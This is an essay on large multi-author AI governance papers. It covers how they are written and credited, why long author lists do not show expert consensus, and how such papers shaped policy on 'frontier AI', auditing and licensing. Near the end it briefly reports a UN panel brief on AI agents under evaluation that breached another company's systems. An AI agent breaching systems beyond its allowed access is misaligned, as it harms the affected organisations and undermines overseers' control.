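# Many-Author AI Governance Papers as Tools for Building Consensus

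## What these papers are and how they are written

A many-author governance paper is a paper on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) whose authors, often twenty or more, come from several institutions and sectors: AI developers (the companies that build AI models), universities, think tanks and civil society groups. One of the best known is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. It lists 24 authors and 22 affiliations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Harvard, the University of Toronto, the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and the law firm Akin Gump. The first six names are marked as the main contributors. Three of the six did much of the writing and research, the other three edited and gave detailed input, and all six helped to convene the group and set the direction. The other 18 authors are listed alphabetically. According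 to a note below the names, authors contributed through writing, editing, research, detailed feedback and a workshop on a draft, and being listed does not commit anyone to every claim. The authors also thank 35 other people for feedback.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who has led three of the four papers described below, calls the largest papers of this kind "megapapers". In *Megapapers and How to Write Them*, he sets rough minimums of 20 authors, 15 institutions and ten disciplines, with people from at least two of four sectors (academia, civil society, industry and government). The number of disciplines matters because many papers within a single science also have long author lists.

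Many-author governance papers differ from other documents that carry many names. People who sign an open letter endorse a text, usually short, that someone else wrote, whereas people listed on a many-author governance paper have worked on the text and may disagree with parts of it. The chapters of an edited volume seldom form a single argument, which is why Brundage excludes such volumes. A system card, in which an AI developer describes a new model and its safety tests, draws on many people and disciplines but typically comes from a single company, and most of the intellectual work is done before the writing starts.

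Intergovernmental reports are closely related to many-author governance papers. Brundage places the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draw on thousands of scientists, at the far end of the same spectrum, and counts the International AI Safety Report as a megapaper. Governments set up both projects and nominate experts to them, whereas a many-author governance paper usually begins with a few researchers who choose a topic and invite others to join.

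### Four papers, 2018 to 2026

An early example is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed how criminals, governments and others could turn AI to harmful ends. Brundage was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted its 26 authors from 14 institutions, one institution short of the threshold that Brundage later proposed. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, to focus the writing. Brundage, Avin and others then drafted the report and sent it to all the attendees and other specialists. Sixteen of the 26 authors appear on the list of workshop participants.

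Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) had 59 authors with 30 affiliations, more than twice as many authors as the earlier paper. Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI, shared the lead with his colleague there Gretchen Krueger, with Avin and Haydn Belfield in Cambridge, and with Jasmine Wang of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. AI companies had begun to publish ethics principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed its own. The paper therefore proposed ten mechanisms for checking what developers claim about safety, security, fairness and privacy.

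- Four concern institutions: audits by third parties, red teaming (deliberate attempts to find out how people could misuse a system or make it fail), bounties for anyone who reports bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents.
- Three concern software: audit trails that record how developers built and deployed a system, research into how models work internally, and machine learning that protects private data.
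- Three concern hardware: security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses, and government funding so that academics can afford enough computing power to test companies' claims.

Each mechanism comes with one recommendation, and several are modest. The recommendation on third-party audits, for example, is only for a task force to research how to conduct and fund them.

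People from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) contributed to both papers, but GovAI led neither. It is a research organisation that aims to inform decision-makers about advanced AI and to train people for the field, with a research team of 17 according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). For some years it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which helps to explain why its website has pages for both reports. One of those pages credits staff of that institute as corresponding authors of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, but none of the five lead authors lists the institute as an affiliation. Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director, was an author on the 2018 paper, and Markus Anderljung is listed last on the 2020 paper.

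Anderljung's is the first name on the 2023 paper, the one that GovAI did lead, together with OpenAI. In the notes to GovAI's *Webinar* on the paper, the organisation names Anderljung, then its head of policy, and OpenAI's Cullen O'Keefe as the lead authors. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argue that self-regulation by companies is unlikely to give enough protection, and that a regulatory regime needs at least three building blocks:

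1. processes for setting safety standards;
2. registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators can see what developers are doing;
3. ways to make developers comply, which might include powers to penalise them or a system of licences.

They also suggest an initial set of standards. A developer would assess a model's risks before deployment, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

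*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, is devoted entirely to the first of the ten mechanisms from 2020. It has 48 authors and 28 listed affiliations. Brundage is again the lead author, this time from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new nonprofit. Noemi Dreksler and Aidan Homewood of GovAI are listed second and third, and two of their colleagues appear further down. No author lists a frontier AI developer as an affiliation, whereas the three earlier papers had OpenAI staff among their authors. Brundage is the only person who is an author on all four papers.

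### From workshop to publication

In an appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the lead authors describe how the paper was written, partly to help others planning similar projects. Work began in earnest with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. A white paper prepared beforehand had divided the subject, trust in AI development, into several dimensions, and the organisers invited experts on them. The appendix lists 35 attendees from universities, industry labs and civil society, and includes a frank paragraph on missing voices.

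Only 14 of those 35 people are among the 59 authors, and three of the five lead authors are not on the attendance list. Some attendees, such as the AI researchers Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, commented on later versions and appear in the acknowledgements instead. The workshop supplied the initial ideas and a core group of writers, but about three-quarters of the authors joined by some other route.

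The authors describe the writing as "semi-modular". Specialists drafted the subsections on mechanisms they knew, and the group revised those drafts heavily as comments arrived and the framing shifted. After the first round of writing and editing, the lead authors looked for new authors whose expertise would complement the workshop group's. Brundage's general advice is much the same. He recommends that a small core agree on a broad vision, perhaps at a workshop, and then recruit more authors during the first drafting.

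Even with the newcomers, the group could not cover every aspect of trust in AI. Outside reviewers raised the same problem, and the lead authors cut the scope in stages to avoid overreach. The largest cut narrowed the subject from trust in general to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. The authors also concentrated on mechanisms that they had expertise in and for which the workshop had found concrete next steps, and they expected other mechanisms to emerge. The ten recommendations therefore partly reflect who took part and are not a ranking of everything that governments and companies could do.

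When dozens of people draft a paper in pieces, someone has to unify the text. Brundage recommends that the core group settle questions of framing and strategy, with input from the authors most affected, while a project manager handles the many smaller decisions. Each section should have a known owner. One or two core authors should regularly edit the whole paper, and one or two people should take responsibility for getting it finished, which Brundage describes as exhausting. The scope grows without limit if there is too little control from the top, but too much control produces a paper that is "superficially mega", with a long list of names on the work of a few.

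Review is also divided by section. External reviewers checked particular portions of the 2020 paper for clarity and accuracy, but the report as a whole was not formally peer reviewed. Brundage thinks formal review of a megapaper is probably a waste of time, because no one person can judge every claim in it. He prefers serious informal review in which each reviewer takes on a specific section or aspect. This is a reasonable way to catch errors within a section, but it is less convincing as a check on the overall argument and the choice of what to leave out. No section reviewer has the job of judging those, so readers depend mainly on the core authors for them.

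### Credit, launch and reasons to join

The four papers credit their authors in different ways, so an author's position on one list cannot be compared with a position on another. In 2018 the authors appear in order of contribution. In 2020 five equal lead authors come first and the rest follow in rough order of contribution. The 2023 paper has two alphabetical blocks, and spelling alone would have put Anderljung at the head of the first. In 2026 the authors single out only Brundage, as corresponding author. Brundage's rule is that the order should be as fair as possible, with any departures explained to the group, and that every author should have made a material contribution, which means at least substantive feedback on the paper. The difference between an author and someone in the acknowledgements can therefore be small. In 2020 reviewing one section could be enough for authorship, while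 some 40 people who gave "valuable input" on earlier versions received only thanks.

Teams plan how they will publicize these papers. Brundage advises them to think about communications early, because the paper is meant to change how people think about its subject. He suggests launching with at least one blog post and perhaps a dedicated website, which the 2020 team had. In 2023 GovAI published a short summary of *Frontier AI Regulation* under the same title, written by three of the paper's authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager. It also held a webinar where the two lead authors discussed the paper with Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face and Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, who had both given feedback on it. The 2026 paper came out together with the new institute, and Fortune covered both in one story, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of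 AVERI*, Brundage presented the paper as an outline of the institute's future work and referred back to the 2020 auditing proposal.

People join these projects for various reasons, and Brundage sees no harm in that so long as the group can still make decisions. Some want a publication that will help their careers. Others want to lend their credibility to a neglected subject or have an excuse to work with a particular person. Still others join to steer the paper toward something they can agree with, and readers of the published paper cannot tell them from the enthusiasts. Organisers have to time their invitations carefully, since some people want to shape the foundations and others will commit only when a project has visible momentum. Brundage suggests that junior researchers start with neglected jobs, such as copy-editing a section or adding references, do them where others can see, and be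 explicit at each stage about whether the work will earn authorship.

Brundage would like to see many more megapapers. He thinks there are so few because academia gives little reward for managing large projects or working across disciplines, and because each author's share of the credit is small. He adds that the topic may not yet be a recognised field when the work starts, so the group has to argue about what the paper is about. He is an admitted enthusiast who reports having spent thousands of hours on such papers, and he was still working on the one about auditing when he wrote the essay.

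## What a long author list shows about agreement

The 48 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* may not all agree with its claims, since people can contribute to a paper without endorsing what it says. Even if they do all agree, the rest of their field may be divided. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines consensus as "a general agreement among experts in a scientific field" based on rigorous evidence gathered over time. By that definition, even a unanimous author list doesn't establish consensus, because the authors are a small fraction of the field's experts and their agreement may be based on a hunch rather than evidence.

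### The non-endorsement notes

Each of these papers has a note on its first page disclaiming full agreement among its authors. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues wrote that being listed did not imply endorsement of every aspect of the report, except for the primary and corresponding authors. Five of the 59 authors therefore endorsed the whole report. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues made no exceptions, even for the six main contributors, so none of the 24 authors formally endorses the entire paper. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues made an exception only for Brundage, one of 48 authors. The two later notes add that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer.

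The reasons for the notes are sensible. The 2020 and 2026 papers point out that many people worked on only some sections, and the 2023 paper cites the size of the group. Few people could honestly vouch for every claim in a paper that runs from chip security to bounties for finding bias. But the wording is so general that readers can't tell whether everyone accepts all but a footnote or a third of the authors reject the main recommendation.

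In his essay on megapapers, Brundage argues that changing what society does requires changing minds, and that a chatbot cannot easily supply the "heft" of "many authors with different backgrounds endorsing a certain set of conclusions". He also recommends the note distancing authors from the conclusions, because it lets people join the work while leaving their employers "some plausible deniability" if the paper causes controversy. He jokes that the wording saved a thousand conversations with legal departments. But distancing authors from the conclusions also weakens the endorsement their names provide.

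Brundage also describes the effort behind a megapaper as a costly signal that a new area of inquiry matters. When dozens of busy people spend time on auditing, they show that they think it deserves attention, whether or not they agree on what auditors should do.

### From author list to consensus

A reader who infers a consensus from a long author list relies on four premises:

1. The authors are experts on the matter.
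2. The organisers drew them from the full range of views in the field.
3. The authors were free to dissent.
4. By signing, they endorsed the claims.

It is easy to grant that the authors are experts, but they are experts in different fields. The 2023 paper had 24 authors, two of whom worked at the law firm Akin Gump. Their names add credibility to the passages on licensing and compliance, but not much to the forecasts of what AI models will be able to do. The more disciplines a paper covers, the smaller the share of its authors who can judge any particular claim, so a paper with 48 authors may have only a handful of experts on a given point.

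The range of views is a bigger problem. Suppose that a field is split 50/50 over a proposal. A convener invites 30 people, 24 supporters and 6 opponents, from a circle that is 80% in favour. All the supporters accept, and so do 3 of the opponents. The paper then has 27 authors, of whom 24 (89%) are in favour, although nobody has lied, changed their mind or come under pressure.

Inviting people from the convener's circle causes most of the distortion, raising support from 50% to 80% before anyone replies. Refusals add the other nine points. If the convener had invited 30 people at random from the whole field, and supporters and opponents had accepted at the same rates as before, about two-thirds of the authors would have been in favour. A convener from the opposite circle could just as easily assemble a list that is 89% against. Readers cannot infer the even split from the names unless they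 know whom the convener invited and who declined.

Many of the same names reappear across megapapers, which Brundage says is no accident, since writing them builds "tight-knit intellectual communities". However, the 2023 and 2026 papers have only four authors in common: Anderljung, Brundage, O'Keefe and Robert Trager. Even so, new authors may not bring new views, because a convener can keep recruiting from the same circle.

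*Frontier AI Regulation* offers some direct evidence about co-authors' freedom to dissent. In its fifth section, Anderljung and colleagues list their main uncertainties "as well as areas of disagreement between the paper's authors". Some of them would have preferred to define frontier AI by the aim of developing new and broad capabilities rather than by the potential for dangerous ones. Such a definition could, for example, cover any model trained with more computing power than the models already on the market. The choice of definition determines which companies a law would cover. A regulator could apply the alternative definition without first judging how dangerous a model might be, but that definition could also cover harmless models. In an appendix, the authors weigh several definitions and find none fully satisfying.

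So the group allowed dissent and recorded it. But the authors do not say how many of them, or which ones, preferred the other definition. That preference is the only view in the section that they attribute to some authors and not others. They present the rest as open questions, such as how soon dangerous capabilities might arise and whether training will stay expensive, and readers cannot tell which of these divided the group and which left everyone unsure.

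Sara Hooker, then at the research lab Cohere For AI, was among the 18 authors listed after the main contributors to the 2023 paper, and a year later published an objection to one of its ideas. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) examines rules that single out a model for scrutiny if its training used more than a fixed amount of computing power, or compute. An American executive order had set the line at 10²⁶ operations and the EU's AI Act at 10²⁵. Hooker concluded that such thresholds, as implemented, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified its number, and small models were overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker proposed a threshold that changes each year with the models released, and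 an index combining several measures of risk.

Hooker only partly disagrees with the 2023 paper. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a very large amount of compute only as an initial way to identify the models that matter, and warned that better data and algorithms could achieve the same results with less. The larger difference is over precaution. Hooker pointed out that the thresholds missed almost every model in use, although those models already presented considerable risk, and asked governments to state which future risks justified the focus. Anderljung and colleagues call anticipating risks a core argument of their paper. The author list doesn't show whether Hooker had these doubts in 2023 or developed them afterwards.

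Researchers in the wider field still disagree about training compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler, two GovAI researchers, defended them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as an imperfect but key tool that regulators should use alongside others. Bommasani uses thresholds as an example of missing consensus, since some researchers favour them if governments design them well, some oppose them, and others would accept them only in combination with closer measures of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats the falling amount of compute needed for a given capability as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation, citing Hooker.

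The remaining premise, that signing means endorsing, is explicitly denied in the notes. A signature is still reasonable evidence that the author found the paper acceptable on the whole, because few people would put their names to a paper they thought harmful. But people who join to steer a text away from something worse can also find it acceptable without believing its conclusions.

### Two author groups on open models

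A long author list does not show consensus, because two papers with long lists can favor different answers to the same question. Something close to this happened with open models. A model is open when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to open-source, at least at first, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. The paper granted that open release had brought large net benefits so far and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. It recommended alternatives such as staged release and controlled access for researchers. GovAI led the paper, and 12 of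 the 22 authors list it as an affiliation.

Three months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models or a web search, which they call the marginal risk. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and disinformation, and found that most past studies had not assessed this risk clearly. They also set out the benefits of openness for competition, science and the distribution of power. The paper's 25 authors, none of whom wrote the earlier paper, include people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which Seger and colleagues name as having released large models openly.

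Both groups could be right. Seger and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that did not yet exist, and Kapoor and colleagues with the evidence on those that did, though they accept that the risk would change as capabilities grew. But the two groups place the burden of proof differently. Seger and colleagues want a rigorous risk assessment before a developer releases a highly capable model, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want critics to show what openness adds to the danger. A policymaker who had read only one of the papers could easily mistake its view for the field's, and comparing the author counts, 22 and 25, would not show what the field thinks.

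The first-page notes also differ. Seger and colleagues reuse the wording of *Frontier AI Regulation*, under which no author has to endorse the whole paper. Kapoor and colleagues describe the views as their own and distance only their employers from them, so their names are somewhat stronger evidence of agreement within the group.

The two groups were in contact. Seger and colleagues thank Peter Cihon of GitHub and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI for comments, and both later co-wrote the second paper. In 2026 Bommasani co-wrote the auditing paper with Noemi Dreksler, Markus Anderljung and Ben Bucknall, who had all co-written the first paper. A list of people who have disagreed in print is better evidence of broad support than a longer list from one circle, although here too, given the note, each of them may accept only part of the proposal.

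### Asking the experts one by one

A survey avoids some of these problems, because each expert answers separately and the researchers can count the people who do not reply. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey that seven researchers at GovAI ran in spring 2023. They invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one experts (55.4%) replied, and their answers were anonymous. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Third-party audits of powerful models before deployment had 98% support.

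Knowing how many people did not answer lets readers calculate the minimum support among everyone invited. Ninety-eight per cent of the 51 respondents is 50 people, so even if all 41 of the others were opposed, 54% of the 92 experts invited would still favour such audits. The same calculation for an author list requires knowing how many people declined to join.

But Schuett and colleagues chose the 92 for their knowledge, availability and willingness to take part, and concede that the selection was probably biased toward experts they already knew. Seven of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and some unnamed respondents may have too. Anderljung and colleagues cite the survey in that paper to support monitoring models after release, so the survey and the author list are not independent evidence. The choice of people can also affect how much agreement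 there appears to be about open models. Just 13.7% of respondents disagreed that companies should openly release powerful models only if they can show that it is safe, and none of the 33 named respondents co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. The statement on audits doesn't specify who would pay, what auditors could see or what would follow from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues address these questions in their 2026 proposal, and they want auditors to examine a company's decision-making as well as its models. The closest statement in the survey, on third-party audits of governance structures, had weaker support, averaging 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.8 for audits of models. Citing the 98% as support for the 2026 proposal would therefore be a mistake.

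### Panels with a procedure

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has rules for choosing authors and handling dissent. As Bommasani describes it, governments and organisations nominate experts after an open call, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. Working groups then meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. When they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, describe competing interpretations, and attach dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence. Some of these practices would take little effort to adopt in a many-author governance paper, especially recording who disagrees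 and about what.

The International AI Safety Report has a similar link to governments but a narrower task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts in writing the 2025 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. A second edition followed in February 2026. Bommasani considers the 2025 report the best available synthesis of the evidence, but notes that its purpose is to identify existing consensus, not to create it. The report found broad agreement that governments should judge the openness of models by its marginal risk, though experts still disagreed about how large that risk was. Elizabeth Seger and Sayash Kapoor, who were the first authors on the two rival papers, both contributed to the report.

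Bommasani thinks there was no real mechanism for forming consensus on AI policy in 2025. He credits several many-author papers, including those by Anderljung and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues, with "inroads towards consensus on specific topics among smaller coalitions of experts", but does not accept them as a substitute for such a mechanism. He has co-authored several many-author papers, so he has no obvious motive to play down what they achieve. He argues that a proper process must be legitimate, meaning experts run it and others in the field can easily take part, and credible, meaning it rests on evidence and is free from outside coercion. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, try this out with a standing working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. He admits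 that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but believes conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem.

Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN had formed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and he added in a footnote that remarks by President Trump might have jeopardized the panel's role. The panel went ahead and first met in March 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* followed on 1 July, with findings in seven areas from economics to human rights, in time for a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that month. In September the panel announced its first thematic brief, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face's systems that summer, and the panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. Its next annual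 report is due to inform a second dialogue in May 2027. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke argues that such a body has to balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility, and loses authority if it fails.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, while *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors. The panel still has a stronger claim to represent the field, because it has a mandate from the UN General Assembly and members from all five UN regions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, nevertheless objects to the definition of AI that its members agreed on, which adapts earlier wording from the OECD and the EU. Salvaggio thinks the panel was trying to be neutral, but that its definition leaves out the people who develop and train AI systems and so makes it harder to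 hold them responsible. Bommasani reports a related criticism of the IPCC, that the search for consensus favours expected outcomes over extreme ones. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

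## How the papers reach policymakers

Governments often act before experts agree, so a many-author governance paper can affect policy without establishing a consensus. Much of that effect is agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and options policymakers consider rather than what they decide. For example, someone who gets a minister to consider third-party audits has helped to set the agenda. Convincing the minister that audits are worth the cost is persuasion, and writing the clause on who may audit whom is drafting law.

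Papers suit agenda-setting because authors can describe a problem and its possible solutions years before a government is ready to act. The opportunity to act may then be brief. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, warns that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Officials in a hurry are likely to start with ideas that someone has already worked out.

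### Four routes

Authors can put a subject on the agenda by naming it. A category determines which systems policymakers group together and which companies a law would cover. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, says that definitions in general can strongly affect policy agendas. The 2023 paper offered the category "frontier AI", and within two months the UK government was using GovAI's definition of it.

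Authors can also give policymakers a list of options. The 2023 paper set out three building blocks (safety standards, reporting and enforcement), and Jess Whittlestone, one of the six main contributors, turned them into advice for governments on the day of publication. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, Whittlestone called for two immediate steps. Governments should find out what developers were doing, and the UK should work towards mandatory reporting by companies that train models above a certain compute threshold. Governments should also bring experts together to develop ways of testing models, a job Whittlestone suggested for the UK's new Foundation Model Taskforce. Officials can do much more with a task for a named and funded body than with a general call for standards. Whittlestone thought enforcement needed more thought and wider consultation.

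Whittlestone's post was part of a launch by four institutions, each with its own audience. OpenAI put the paper by Anderljung and colleagues on its website on 6 July 2023. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a page about it the same day and said it was important to start regulating frontier AI immediately. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience addressed the British government, and GovAI published a short summary on 10 July. The paper had 22 affiliations, so many institutions could promote it. But all four of these institutions had people among the authors, so a policymaker who heard of the paper from each of them had not heard four independent opinions.

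The remaining route is authors who later work in government or help to write rules. Jade Leung, another of the six main contributors, co-founded GovAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* profile. Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reports that Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and from August 2025 was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with a leading role in setting up the institute. The same announcement says Leung would leave both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, becoming the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

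Markus Anderljung went from proposing rules to helping draft them. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names him as a vice-chair of one of the four working groups that wrote the EU's code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the final text, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts to help companies comply with the AI Act. GovAI also lends staff to governments and international bodies, including the UK's technology department and the OECD in 2025.

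However, an author's later job is weak evidence that a paper had an effect. Governments hire people for the same expertise that gets them invited onto papers. Leung helped found GovAI years before the 2023 paper and could well have reached the same posts without the paper.

### When a paper deserves credit

A paper deserves credit for a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The idea was not already common when the paper came out.
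2. Citations, copied wording or people connect the paper to the outcome.
3. The outcome would probably have been different without the paper.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, because policymakers respond to many things besides papers. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff compared how the American public and federal policymakers discussed AI over time. Policymakers' attention tended to follow public discussion, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. ChatGPT had made AI a public preoccupation by mid-2023, so governments would have been looking for ways to regulate it whether or not any particular paper had appeared.

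### The term "frontier AI"

The term "frontier AI" is older than the 2023 paper. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) found several examples from 2018 in news archives. China Daily quoted China's science minister on "key and frontier AI-related science issues", and CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Chinese researchers wrote the first academic articles to use the term, in 2019. The British academic Jack Stilgoe was therefore mistaken when he wrote, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, that OpenAI had coined it.

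These early writers mostly used "frontier" to mean advanced, but Anderljung and colleagues applied it to models that could threaten public safety. Twenty days after their paper came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, which its *Our mission* describes as an industry non-profit for the safe development of frontier AI. Staff from three of the four companies had co-written the paper. Twenty days is too short for the paper to have inspired a new industry body, so both more likely came out of the same conversations. The founders also defined frontier models differently, as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, without mentioning danger.

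The evidence of direct influence is better in the UK. On 7 September 2023 the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, quoted the government's definition, which refers to "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". That phrase is part of a 20-word passage that also appears in GovAI's July summary of the paper. The paper itself words the point differently, so officials seem to have copied the summary or something based on it.

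The definition did not last long. By the end of October, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) was defining frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, which is much closer to the companies' version. The government said it had built on definitions from civil society and industry, but did not name them. The summit's discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, cites only the government's introduction to the event for its definition. The taskforce also dropped "frontier" from its name on 2 November, when it became the AI Safety Institute, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced.

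American legislators kept the word "frontier" and defined it by computing power. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, counts a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same term and threshold. The American executive order of October 2023 had used the same figure, and others besides Anderljung and colleagues had also suggested computing power as a criterion. The meaning is still unsettled. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, and includes AI agents and robots built on the most advanced models.

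The term therefore did not originate with the paper. GovAI does deserve some credit for the taskforce's definition, which was new and which officials copied word for word. But the government had announced the taskforce and its £100 million in April 2023, before the paper existed, so the demonstrable effect is on how the government described the taskforce's work. The word "frontier" might also have spread without help. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* suggests that part of its appeal is its pleasant associations in Washington, from Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act.

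### Third-party auditing

The 2020 paper asked only for research into third-party auditing, but the 2026 paper proposed a full system of audits. Later that year, two leading developers gave outsiders unusually close access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

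Auditing was a familiar idea long before either paper, so the sequence may owe less to them than it appears to. Accountants have audited companies for well over a century, and researchers were testing algorithms for bias before 2020. The 2020 paper applied the practice to AI developers' claims about their own work. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside banks on behalf of the regulator, which suggests a debt to finance at least as much as to a paper on AI.

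The clearest link between the papers is Miles Brundage, who led both. His persistence is good evidence that authors can keep an idea in circulation for six years, but it doesn't show why Anthropic and OpenAI acted when they did. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, so the two organizations had already worked together. New laws also gave companies reasons to want outside checks. GovAI's plans for 2026 placed auditing research within its work on how companies could meet new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

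The arrangements also differ from an independent audit, since each company chose its own evaluators and has some control over what they publish. The papers probably helped make it normal to ask AI developers to accept outside scrutiny. The case that the papers led the two companies to grant access, or shaped its terms, is much weaker.

### Licensing

Anderljung and colleagues raised licences for frontier AI as one of several ways to make developers comply with safety standards. Whittlestone went further in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience post, giving a personal view that some form of licensing would probably be necessary, along with rules to protect competition and make developers liable for some harms. The idea was already well known. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed licences to a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023, seven weeks before the paper appeared. In September,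 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing.

Licensing was on the agenda, but the main laws that followed did not adopt it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all impose duties on developers of the most capable models, but none requires a developer to obtain a licence before training one. China's rules come closer, since many companies there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer generative AI to the public. But the regulator published a draft of those rules in April 2023, before the paper, and they govern public services, not the training of frontier models.

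Reporting, another of the paper's building blocks, has done much better than licensing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither proposal's outcome is a good measure of the paper's success, because its authors had limited control over what legislators chose. They offered several options that others were also proposing, and legislators preferred the less intrusive ones. Licensing also faced the objection that it would protect large companies from competition, and adding more authors would not have removed that objection.

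### What researchers have measured

Individual cases are hard to interpret, so evidence from many policymakers at once is useful. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports a field experiment on whether stories get legislators' attention as effectively as expert information does. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, assigning each at random to one of six messages. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The messages also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators.

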